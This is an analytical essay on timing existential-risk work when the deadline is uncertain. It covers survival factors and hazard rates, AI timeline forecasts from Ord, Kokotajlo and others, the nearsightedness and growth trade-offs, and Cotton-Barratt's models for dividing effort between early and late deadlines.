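# When to spend resources on existential risk: early or late, when the deadline is unknown

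## What is being timed, and how uncertain is the deadline?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, or that some disaster permanently destroys most of its potential. The usual candidates are asteroid impacts, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. People working on these risks have limited money and time, and they mostly don't know when the crucial work will have to be ready. So they have to decide how much to use now and how much to invest in being able to do more later.

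Suppose a town lies below an old river embankment. The townspeople can fill sandbags today. They can also train volunteers and survey the bank for weak spots, which makes later sandbagging faster or better, or they can save their money to spend later. Filling sandbags is *direct work*, meaning work whose output itself reduces the risk. Training, surveying and saving are *preparation*, which increases the amount or quality of later direct work. The *deadline* is the last date on which finished work still makes a difference, here the night the river comes over the embankment. Sandbags that arrive after that night and money still in savings do nothing to prevent the flood.

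If the townspeople knew the date, they would have little more than a scheduling problem, but they only have a *deadline distribution*, a set of probabilities for the possible dates: perhaps one chance in ten for this winter, two in ten for the next five winters, and so on. When the risk is AI, people usually call this distribution their "timelines".

In comparing early with late work, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls direct work "object-level" and preparation "meta-level". He also supplied the term "nearsightedness".

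| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each further unit of work achieves less than the one before | The first hour of cleaning a kitchen does more than the fifth |
| Logarithmic returns | Each doubling of total work adds the same benefit, so one more unit is worth an amount proportional to 1 divided by the total | A language learner gains as much from going from 1,000 words to 2,000 as from 2,000 to 4,000 |
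| Neglectedness | How little work others do, or will do, on a problem before its deadline | A shared fence that no neighbour has offered to mend |
| Nearsightedness | The loss of value when people work long before the deadline and cannot yet see what they will need | Parents who buy football boots for a newborn and guess the size |
| Leverage | The expected good that a unit of resources does if a given deadline turns out to be the true one | A sandbag does a lot if the flood comes tonight, and little if it comes after the bag has rotted |
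| Spending rate | The share of a funder's capital that the funder spends in a year | A pensioner who draws £4,000 a year from £100,000 spends at 4% |
| Pivot cost | What a person or organisation loses in time, skill, staff or reputation by changing direction | A baker who retrains as a plumber gives up her customers and ten years of practice |

### Deadlines differ from risk to risk

EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes that an asteroid impact is about as likely in one decade as in the next, whereas climate change will probably have only moderate effects in the near term and potentially large ones later. The cause of the damage can also depend on the date. Drastic climate damage within ten years would likely come from a feedback effect that nobody foresaw, while over a century it would likely come from the accumulation of warming from emissions. Someone worried about the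 next decade would therefore study feedbacks, and someone worried about the next century would work on emissions.

Experts disagree about when the decisive period for AI will come. Some expect it within a year or two and others after 2050, so the same five-year project can look too slow to help or well timed, depending on the forecast.

### The hazard rate and the five-year book

The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance per year that the deadline arrives, given that it has not yet arrived. For example, the chance that a boiler breaks down this winter, given that it still works in October, is a hazard rate. The hazard rate is very small and constant for asteroids, but rises over time for climate damage.

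If h is constant, the chance that the deadline is still in the future after t years is exp(−ht), called the *survival factor*. To derive this, we can divide the t years into short steps of length d. Each step multiplies the chance by 1 − hd, and the product of these fractions approaches exp(−ht) as the steps shrink. A planner can multiply a project's value by the survival factor, provided that the project delivers its full value if it finishes in time and no value if it finishes late.

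In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers whether to write another book. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought for a while that the world was too close to the critical moment for that. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, because its author has to plan it, win a contract, write it, wait for the publisher, and then wait another year or more for readers to act on it. But Ord gives only about a one in five chance that *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes civilisation on a large scale (for example, by leaving half of all people permanently unemployable), comes within five years. A new book therefore keeps about 80% of the value he would have assigned to it if he had ignored that possibility.

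Setting exp(−5h) equal to 0.8 gives an h of about 4.5% a year. At 10% a year the same book would keep 61% of its value, and at 20% a year, 37%. These are continuous rates; a one in ten chance in each calendar year would instead give 0.9⁵, or 59%.

The inverse of this factor is how many times as much good the book must do as a project with immediate benefits to be equally worthwhile. This is 1.25 times at 4.5% a year and about 1.65 times at 10%. That is not a high bar if, as Ord thinks, a person's best option is quite often several times better than the second best. He also warns that survival is only one consideration, and that how neglected direct work on AI safety is now can sometimes matter more.

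### How wide the AI forecasts are

People disagree about AI timelines partly because they are predicting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes three periods: the time until a system has some capability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Only the last matches the definition of a deadline.

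The gaps between such events could be long. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival. Two people with the same forecast could therefore name years a decade apart because they are timing different events.

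Ord chose his threshold to help with planning, because transformative AI will probably seriously disrupt plans that produce results after it arrives. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord called the threshold "the deadline for alignment", where alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Besides his own forecast, Ord reports one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects much slower progress. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published the newest and fastest forecast on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

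| Forecaster and date | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him in March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050 |
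| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
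| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's 2050 is easy to misread, because it holds only if AGI comes before 2100 at all. Multiplying through by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which pushes the overall median into the later 2050s. (This is rough, since it combines the medians of separate answers.)

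The survival factor for Ord's book varies widely across these rows. It is 80% on Ord's own numbers, about one half on Kokotajlo's March numbers, and a little over 90% on the panel's, if the 20% chance by 2039 is spread evenly over the years until then. On the November forecast, only 35% to 65% is left by the end of 2027, before the author has a manuscript. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but adjusting them will not close a gap that large.

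Kokotajlo's group has also changed its forecasts considerably. At the end of December 2025 it forecast superintelligence in 2034, about three years later than before, and Kokotajlo gave his own date as "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Eleven months later the group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI.

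The biggest reason for the November change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it did historically, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model.

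These estimates are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would overturn the conclusion. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and adds that companies or governments may slow development. Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from usage data inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap widened at OpenAI between June and October. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released the same detail, and METR's estimate is about Anthropic, so the two findings could both be right.

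The panel's slow forecast is weakened by its timing, because its members answered in the spring, before METR's report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had been too slow, superforecasters most of all. Errors over 18 months don't settle a date decades away, but they make it hard to treat 2050 as the sensible default. Someone planning in late 2026 has good reason to put more weight on the next two years than Ord did in March, though the new evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a much later deadline.

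### What a quiet year does to the estimate

If the hazard is constant, a year without the deadline arriving doesn't change the chance that it arrives in the next year. At 4.5% a year, the median wait is 15.5 years (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the hazard, h), and after a quiet year it is still 15.5 years. The median *date* therefore becomes a year later with each quiet year. The original forecast implied this shift, although to an outsider the forecaster seems to keep changing the prediction to avoid being wrong.

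The hazard need not be constant. In an essay on how long AI agents work at a task before they fail, Ord describes the standard generalisation, the Weibull distribution, in which the survival factor is exp(−(t/λ)^k). Here λ sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is less than 1, the hazard falls with time. This is called the Lindy effect, where the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If k is greater than 1, the hazard rises, as it does with ageing.

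Suppose three people each give a 20% chance that the deadline falls within five years, and five years pass without it arriving. The person who assumes a constant hazard still gives 20% for the next five years. The person with a k of one half now gives 9%, and the person with a k of 2 gives 49%. Whether those five years make the deadline more or less urgent therefore depends on k.

Nobody knows what the hazard for AI is, and that is a good reason to expect it to fall eventually. Imagine even odds between a world where h is 20% a year and one where it is 2%. The average is 11%. After five quiet years, the probability of being in the slow world has risen to about 71% and the average has dropped to about 7%, although the hazard never changed in either world. Ord suggests that a mixture of forecasts from several disagreeing experts would be a reasonable distribution to hold, and such a mixture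 tends to have the long tail that comes with a falling hazard.

The near term looks different because the hazard rises before it falls. Ord's own percentiles imply a hazard of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, about 6.5% from then until 2038, and under 2% across the tail. Kokotajlo's percentiles from March imply a similar rise and fall. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, giving 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends without such AI, the chance for the next term rises from 35% to 49% (35 divided by the remaining 72). The estimate shifts towards later terms only if the next term also ends without it, which leaves 35% for the following term and 65% for everything after that.

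All this assumes that the only new evidence is that the deadline hasn't arrived yet. Other evidence can outweigh that. In 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's group moved its forecast dates earlier even though the deadline had not arrived.

A missed date is also weaker evidence against a forecaster than people tend to think. In *AI #194*, thezvi points out that with well-calibrated forecasts, half of all events happen after the median, and expects critics to call the 2027 forecasts discredited anyway if 2027 turns out ordinary. If one forecaster gave 50% for arrival by the end of 2027 and another gave 2%, then the first gave a quiet 2027 a 50% chance and the second gave it 98%. A quiet 2027 would therefore shift the odds toward the second forecaster by a factor of about two, which is real evidence but far from a refutation of the first.

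### Why the median date makes a bad plan

Suppose a planner reduces Ord's forecast to a single date, 2038. A ten-year project begun in 2026 then counts in full, and a fifteen-year project counts for nothing. Under Ord's full distribution, the ten-year project keeps a little under 60% of its value and the fifteen-year project keeps more than 40%. Planning to the single date therefore overvalues projects shorter than twelve years and gives no value to longer ones.

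The most likely period is no better as a guide. On Kokotajlo's March figures, that is the next presidential term, and a plan built only for it would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Such a plan would include no hedge against early arrival and would miss what people could do with a longer wait. A date's probability also doesn't measure how much good the work would do if that date were the true one, so planning for the most likely date may not do the most good.

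Ord also warns against the opposite misuse of uncertainty, where an official uses the wide range of dates to justify picking the one that suits him. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot act as if it won't, just because the experts also find "no eruption" credible. Waiting for the experts to agree won't help either, since the uncertainty will probably last until the events are under way, when only blunt and hasty responses remain. In the July interview with Wiblin, Ord kept his median at 2038 but still could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

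## Which kinds of work are worth more early, and which late?

The survival factor measures only whether a project will finish in time, not whether an hour of work does more good in 2026 or in 2036 if both come before the deadline. Ord's July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* describes five effects that make the value of an hour depend on its date. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, and the other four, course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth, are reasons to start early.

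### Nearsightedness

Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn that a different risk, or a different part of AI, mattered more. Perhaps mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or regulation would have achieved more than technical research. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she exposed herself to more bad luck than she had to, since she could have done the work later, when she knew more. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easier.

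These losses multiply, so a few ordinary doubts can greatly reduce the value of her research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has an even chance of picking the right risk, an even chance of picking the right approach to it, and an even chance that nobody else would have done the work. If these chances are independent, her research is worth one eighth of what it would have been worth if she had known all three answers. If later tools would also halve the labour, it is worth one sixteenth.

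H. G. Wells described nuclear weapons in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, 18 years before physicists discovered the neutron and 31 years before anyone used such a weapon. But his bombs were small and burned indefinitely, leaving old war zones uninhabitable. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that real nuclear weapons are quite different. Someone preparing for Wells's bombs in 1914 would have been right about the general danger but wrong about most of the details.

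### Four reasons to start early

*Course setting* means finding out that an effort is going in the wrong direction and changing its direction. It is worth more early, because more of the work is still to come and can benefit from the change. In Ord's example, people concerned with existential risk are training specialists for one risk when they should be building up more general labour. If they notice five years into a thirty-year effort, they can redirect 25 years of work, compared with only five years if they notice after 25. Ord counted his own essay as course setting.

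*Self-improvement* lets a person or organisation do more with each later hour. Someone who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than someone who takes it at 50. Ord includes only improvements that last and need little upkeep, such as better time management or more political influence. He thinks that lowering the risk of collapse is a particularly important form of self-improvement for an organisation.

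*Growth* increases the number of hours available later, and it can compound. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. A movement can grow faster because some recruits recruit others, and Ord thought it could grow by more than 10% a year until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. He suggested that one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours. A hundredfold increase takes about 25 years at 20% a year and 48 years at 10%, so his estimate holds only if growth is very fast or the deadline is distant.

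Ord has since given a real example, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He founded it with the philosopher Will MacAskill in 2009, and he reports that more than 10,000 people had joined 17 years later. Starting from the two founders, membership grew by an average of about 65% a year. This average makes growth look easier than it usually is, because two people can double their number much more easily than 5,000 can, and because Ord chose a success. He also warned in 2014 that growing too quickly may change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse.

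Growth and self-improvement are easy to confuse once growth levels off. Suppose an organisation that raises $10,000 a year learns to raise $1,000,000 a year and then stays at that level. It raises an extra $990,000 in each remaining year, but the gain no longer compounds.

*Serial depth* is the number of stages that have to be done one after another. If a research problem has five stages and each takes two years, the first has to begin at least ten years before the deadline, however many people are available at the end. Starting early also avoids the diminishing returns from putting many people on the same stage at once.

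Ord was least sure about this last effect. Leaving all research until the final year is obviously wrong, but he couldn't say how much earlier it has to begin. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most, which would give little reason to start specific research decades ahead. He also didn't know how to weigh an early start against the risk of working on the wrong problem. Researchers still disagree about whether progress on AI alignment is serial. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects Nate Soares's view that it is serial while progress in AI capabilities can go on in parallel, and says Soares gives no real evidence for this view.

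### How large the effects are, and which resources escape them

Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought it equally plausible that labour spent on growth, or on finding a better direction, had ten times as much value. He based these guesses on a qualitative account of the effects, and said that quantitative models might change his conclusions. If both guesses were right for the same person, her work on growth or direction would be worth a hundred times as much as her specific research, so the guesses could be several times too large and still change what she should do.

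Nearsightedness matters less for general-purpose resources because their owner can decide later how to use them. Ord's examples are money, earning potential, political influence and advocates for the cause. If a town stores sandbags cut to fit the north bank and the river breaks through in the south, it has wasted most of its effort, whereas savings would have let it buy whatever the south bank needed.

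Some skills and kinds of influence are much more general than others. An engineer who learns quickly will be useful with many kinds of AI, while an expert in one system's internals may not be. Influence with a particular minister ends when that minister leaves office. Relatedly, Ord says in his 2026 essay that people who take late deadlines seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments.

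When the Global Priorities Project, the research group for which Ord wrote the 2014 essay, shared it on the EA Forum, one reader objected that concrete research teaches people things that abstract planning would not. The reader also said that a movement may disband or its members lose interest before they do the work they postponed, and that a brilliant AI researcher should probably do AI research, whatever the average value of recruiting. Ord accepts part of this. He wanted some specialist research early on, to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter, and because results help to attract support. But he valued that research mainly for guiding later work and helping the movement grow, while the reader thought the direct results counted too.

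Another reader argued that if the amount of AI safety work is growing, someone who starts early does a larger share of the total. A third replied that the early worker takes the easiest tasks and leaves harder ones for everyone who follows, so the two effects cancel. The reply is right if the later workers arrive before the deadline. With logarithmic returns, for example, the benefit depends on the total work done by the deadline, regardless of who contributed first. The effects don't cancel if early work attracts more work later, or if the deadline comes before the later workers do. Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a similar point in his reply to Ord.

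### How well has early safety research aged?

A second tenfold estimate appeared in 2023. Conjecture, an AI safety company, had published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* on 15 February, criticising an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the comments, Christiano replied that most of the safety community's work is at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. (The attribution comes from a reader of *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, who reposted the passage as "Paul's argument".)

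Christiano was making an argument about the pace of AI progress, not giving career advice. He argued that faster progress now could mean slower progress later, and that this may be worthwhile because the later years are more valuable. If the world loses one year now but gains half a year near the end, and can do twice as much good with a year then as with a year now, the gain offsets the loss. By 2023 he thought faster progress was probably harmful on balance, but less harmful than people who ignore this effect think.

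He also said that the *average* penalty may be smaller than tenfold. This is possible if a few early projects do very well. Suppose nine out of ten early projects are worth a tenth as much as late work, and the other is worth the same as late work. The typical early project is then worth 10% as much as late work, but the average is 19%, a roughly fivefold penalty. A funder who can pick the good projects in advance therefore faces a much smaller penalty than one who can't.

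The comment gives no calculation for the tenfold figure, and nobody tests it in the replies. Christiano thought it fairly likely that he would later take the harsher view that really good safety work began only when researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. His agreement with Ord is also weak confirmation. Ord was comparing 2014 with a danger 25 to 35 years away, and Christiano was writing nine years later, when the danger seemed closer and the penalty should have been smaller. Either most of the value lies in the last few years before the deadline, or both tenfold figures are just round numbers meaning "much less".

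Whether to wait can depend on whether the penalty for acting early is twofold or tenfold. Suppose the hazard rate is 10% a year and someone can postpone a project for ten years. There is a 37% chance that the deadline will still be ahead after the delay. Waiting therefore gives 3.7 times the expected value of acting now if the project would be ten times as valuable later, but only 0.74 times if it would be twice as valuable. These figures overstate the value of waiting, because on Christiano's account the extra value comes from being close to the danger. After ten years she may still not be close to it, and she may not be able to tell whether she is.

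People disagree about how much difference it made to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) early. In RLHF, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano argued that it was increasingly certain that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, so the safety researchers who worked on it had sped up AI progress very little. Conjecture answered that markets often miss ideas that look obvious afterwards, and that even a small early speed-up can matter. If Christiano is right, RLHF did little harm by speeding up AI, but its early developers also deserve less credit for any safety benefit, because other people would have produced that too. Ord described this kind of loss under nearsightedness, and it can affect even useful research.

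Evidence from outside AI is thin. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 attempts to address a problem at least a decade ahead, without experience of similar problems. It considered how early each action came, whether scientists agreed on the solution, how specific the solution was, and how much feedback people had while developing it. Only six cases seemed promising enough to investigate further, including efforts against antibiotic resistance, preparations for geomagnetic storms, and encryption that could withstand quantum computers.

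In what it describes as a short search for impressive examples of early work, AI Impacts found no other case clearly as prescient as that of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who kept a nuclear patent secret in 1934, eleven years before the first use of the bomb. According to AI Impacts, the other cases fell short mainly because people had more feedback or acted with fewer years to spare. This fits Ord's view that people do better when they can see the problem. But the search doesn't show how often early work succeeds, because the researchers did not follow a representative set of early projects to see how many failed.

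An old research project can leave something useful behind even if its results are obsolete. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) argues that if human expertise multiplies what AI assistants can produce near the deadline, each unit of expertise built now yields ten times as much research at that point. The post calls its models highly simplified. Vladimir_Nesov, in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, adds that future AI researchers could take up even an unfinished agenda. In Ord's terms, both arguments treat direct work as something that can also serve as preparation. They reduce the penalty for doing it early but don't show that the original results will last.

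### The decade of preparation is over

Ord concluded in 2014 that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more into research on specific risks in the decades after that. For AI, he relied on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the leading researchers among them said 2050, which left 25 to 35 years.

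The decade ended in 2024. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, only two years before the survey's date, although the two events aren't the same. On these numbers, the deadline has hardly moved, and the main change is that 12 of the years before it have passed. Other forecasts have moved much more. Ord cites a chart from the forecasting site Metaculus in which the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period.

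Ord's reasoning depends on how much time is left, so it leads to different advice now. The table applies it to four possible waits, using the fundraising example above and a 3% annual investment return.

| Years until the deadline | Hours of labour that one invested hour's pay buys at the deadline | Yearly growth needed for a tenfold return on recruiting | Extra money from raising $1,000,000 a year instead of $10,000 |
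|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.1 | 10% | $24.8 million |
| 12 | 1.4 | 21% | $11.9 million |
| 5 | 1.2 | 58% | $5.0 million |
| 2 | 1.1 | 216% | $2.0 million |

With 25 years left, recruiting can return ten times the effort put into it at a growth rate Ord thought realistic. With 12 years left, it needs about twice that rate, which a young movement might manage. With two years left, the movement would have to more than triple every year, and the new people would still need time to learn the work. So Ord's guess that growth is worth ten times as much no longer holds under the early forecasts, and under his own forecast it holds only for unusually good opportunities.

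Course setting stays worthwhile closer to the deadline because it can be quick. A team with 24 months left can spend one month choosing a direction and still get more done overall if this raises productivity in the other 23 months by more than about 4.3%. With six months left, a month of planning has to raise productivity in the other five by more than 20%.

Nearsightedness is also less of a problem than it was, at least for early deadlines. Ord expects that if transformative AI comes in 2028, the companies, technologies and US president will be much the same as today, so people can design research and policy around them. If it comes in 2035, most of that may have changed. He points out that nine years ago there were no large language models or transformers, the type of neural network they run on. Specific work for a 2035 deadline still risks much of the loss he described in 2014.

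These changes mean that people working on AI should now do a larger share of direct work than Ord recommended in 2014, and should mostly choose preparation that produces results within a year or two. But switching completely would be a mistake while the deadline may still be decades away. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that recruiting and training remain greatly underrated, because a little time spent bringing an equally talented friend into the field can add a second career. That argument weakens as the deadline approaches, because the friend has less time to contribute before it. Building a strong AI safety community in China, an example from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, would probably take a long time, so it has to begin well before anyone needs it.

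The right mix also depends on who is choosing. AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* advises people who can't contribute now to consider preparing for the possibility that AGI arrives after 2027. They give up little valuable direct work by training, so even a modest chance of a later deadline makes it worthwhile.

Ord's original advice has held up much better for risks that are still distant. He thought in 2014 that the 22nd century might well contain more existential risk than the 21st. Someone concerned with those later risks still has many decades for growth to compound, and knows even less about what the final work will require.

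## How should work be divided between early and late deadlines?

A researcher can aim this year's work at a deadline in 2028 or at one in 2045, and the choice often changes what she does. For 2028, she might assume that AI will look much as it does now and try to solve a few cases on that assumption. If she is preparing for 2045, she might instead look for a more general solution or train students. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that preparing for the more likely date can be a mistake, because far fewer people will have worked on the problem if the deadline comes early.

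If the river floods this winter, the town below the embankment will have only the sandbags that its few volunteers can fill by then. If the flood comes in twenty years, the town will be richer and will have had two decades to fill them. With diminishing returns, one more bag is worth more in the first case. So it may be better to prepare for a flood this winter, even if it is less likely than the later one.

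Ord's 2014 essay mostly recommended preparation in the near term. Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's reasons but thought uncertainty about the deadline strengthened the case for direct work now. Many people will be able to work on a late risk, but only people already working can do anything about an early one.

### Why one more unit is worth 1 divided by the total

How much more an early unit of work is worth depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, x units of work have a benefit of k ln(x) plus a constant, where k is a fixed number. The value of one more unit is the slope of that curve, k/x, so a researcher-year added to 20 others is worth ten times as much as one added to 200.

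Cotton-Barratt had already explained in a 2014 essay why returns might be logarithmic. Suppose a problem has difficulty D, meaning that people solve it only after D units of work, with no partial solution before then. If they knew D, only reaching that total would matter. But for many research problems, nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt considers the uncertainty wide enough for his argument if no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000, has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

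The simplest way to represent such ignorance is to give every tenfold range between a lowest difficulty, a, and a highest, c, the same probability. The chance that x units of work are enough is then ln(x/a)/ln(c/a), and one more unit raises it by about 1/(x ln(c/a)). For example, if D lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, each of the four tenfold ranges has a 25% chance of containing D, and each doubling of the work adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. One more researcher-year adds about 0.54 points when the total is 20 and about 0.054 points when it is 200.

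This curve describes what people should expect before they know the answer, and the actual result may still be all or nothing. There is some evidence that whole fields also have roughly logarithmic returns, because they contain problems of varying difficulty and researchers solve the easy ones first. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's finding that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States followed a similar pattern. Logarithmic returns would produce both patterns, although other factors may also have slowed drug development.

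The same relation appears in a common method for choosing causes, which multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Tractability* here means the share of the problem that people solve for a given percentage increase in resources. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this formula is true by definition and makes no prediction by itself. The formula implies logarithmic returns only if importance and tractability stay constant as spending rises. Neglectedness is 1 divided by the total resources, so an early deadline, with less total work before it, scores well.

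### Two models from 2015

Cotton-Barratt compared two periods. "Soon" meant that roughly human-level AI would arrive within 20 years, or by about 2035, and "later" meant 20 to 70 years, or about 2035 to 2085. His first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. The value of one more unit of work for the early deadline, divided by the value of one more unit for the late deadline, is

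(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early).

Here p is the probability of facing that deadline, n is how relevant today's work will be after adjusting for nearsightedness, and r is the total relevant work people will have done by then. The last ratio is inverted because a larger total makes each unit of work worth less.

He collected guesses for these ratios, and for one more that his second model needs, from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

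| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8, after a discussion | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 5, without discussion | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 5, without discussion | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late to early | 5, without discussion | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so an extra unit of work for the early deadline was worth about three times as much as one for the late deadline, even though these researchers thought the late deadline was four to five times as likely.

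The second model assumes that existing work leads to more work. If people have done W units so far and the total grows at a rate g until the deadline, T years away, they end with W exp(gT). One extra unit now raises this to (W + 1) exp(gT), a fractional increase of 1/W whatever T is. With logarithmic returns, the extra benefit is therefore about k/W for every deadline, so the comparison depends only on the probability and the amount of work already done. The value of early-deadline work relative to late-deadline work is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so late-deadline work was about one and a half times as valuable.

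Cotton-Barratt chose these models to be wrong in opposite directions. The first assumes that work attracts no further work, though it usually attracts some. The second assumes that a field grows exponentially until its deadline, however distant, which no field can do. He expected the truth to lie between them. In the first model, work for the late deadline would catch up with work for the early one if each unit of late work attracted another 2.3 equally relevant units before the deadline and early work attracted none. He therefore thought that people preparing for late AI should choose projects largely for their ability to attract attention and more researchers.

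The estimates are too uncertain to support a precise ratio. Taking the lowest guess for every term in the first model gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. No one person held all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He also warned that the calculation should use the average of 1/r, where r is the amount of work others do. This can be much larger than 1 divided by the average of r. Suppose others are equally likely to do 2 or 18 units of work. The average is 10, which suggests a value of 0.1, but the average of 1/2 and 1/18 is 0.28. Uncertainty about how much others will do therefore makes extra work more valuable, because that work would help most if others did little.

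These were a handful of colleagues' guesses in 2015 and aren't suitable as estimates for 2026, but the models are still useful for finding what would change the answer. If the other medians were right, the first model would favour the early deadline if its probability were above about 6%, and the second if it were above 25%. Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts from March 2026 both put the probability of transformative AI before 2035 above 25%, while the expert panel's probably puts it below. But the other ratios have changed too, because only nine years of the "soon" period are left and people who expected AI soon have spent the past decade working on it.

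Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would neglect early deadlines by default. People tend to care about close, concrete dangers, which would favour early deadlines, but they also fear looking foolish. If a researcher works on early AI because she rightly gives it a 1% chance, then in most of the other 99% of cases people will later think the chance was practically zero and she wasted her career. He guessed that this fear was the stronger influence, at least in 2015. He also saw a risk in overcorrecting, since a large and confident effort aimed at early AI could make it harder to get attention for the problem later if AI didn't arrive.

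### Does impact lose nine tenths of its value per decade?

A much steeper estimate comes from a comment on a September 2022 follow-up to *AI x-risk reduction*, an essay about choosing academia over industry. The follow-up had suggested that early deadlines might be hopeless and already receive too much attention. The commenter replied that, if the community kept growing at its current pace, people might do almost 1,000 times as much work before a deadline 20 years away as before one five years away. The commenter estimated that delaying impact by a decade makes it perhaps ten times less valuable. This combined a factor of 20 for the greater neglect of early deadlines with a halving because the problem might be more tractable later. Another commenter's best guess was a factor of three to five, though they didn't think ten was crazy.

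These numbers depend almost entirely on how fast total work grows. A factor of 1,000 over 15 years means growth of 58% a year, or a hundredfold per decade. The commenter went on to use a factor of 20 per decade, which requires only 35% a year. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues expected much slower growth. Their median estimate was ten times as much work by the late deadline, and because the midpoints of the two periods are 35 years apart, that is roughly a doubling per decade. The tenfold figure is best read as a guess made during fast growth in a small field, and it would fall once that growth slowed.

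This estimate from the 2022 comment compares deadlines and is a reason to prepare for the earlier one, whereas Ord's and Christiano's tenfold penalties for early work compare dates for doing the same work and are reasons to wait. All three guesses could be right. In that case, specific technical research done now for a distant deadline has two disadvantages, because later researchers will know better what to do and there will be many more of them. Someone who finds both arguments convincing should either work on the early deadline or do something that makes the later researchers more numerous or more effective.

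### A rule for dividing a budget

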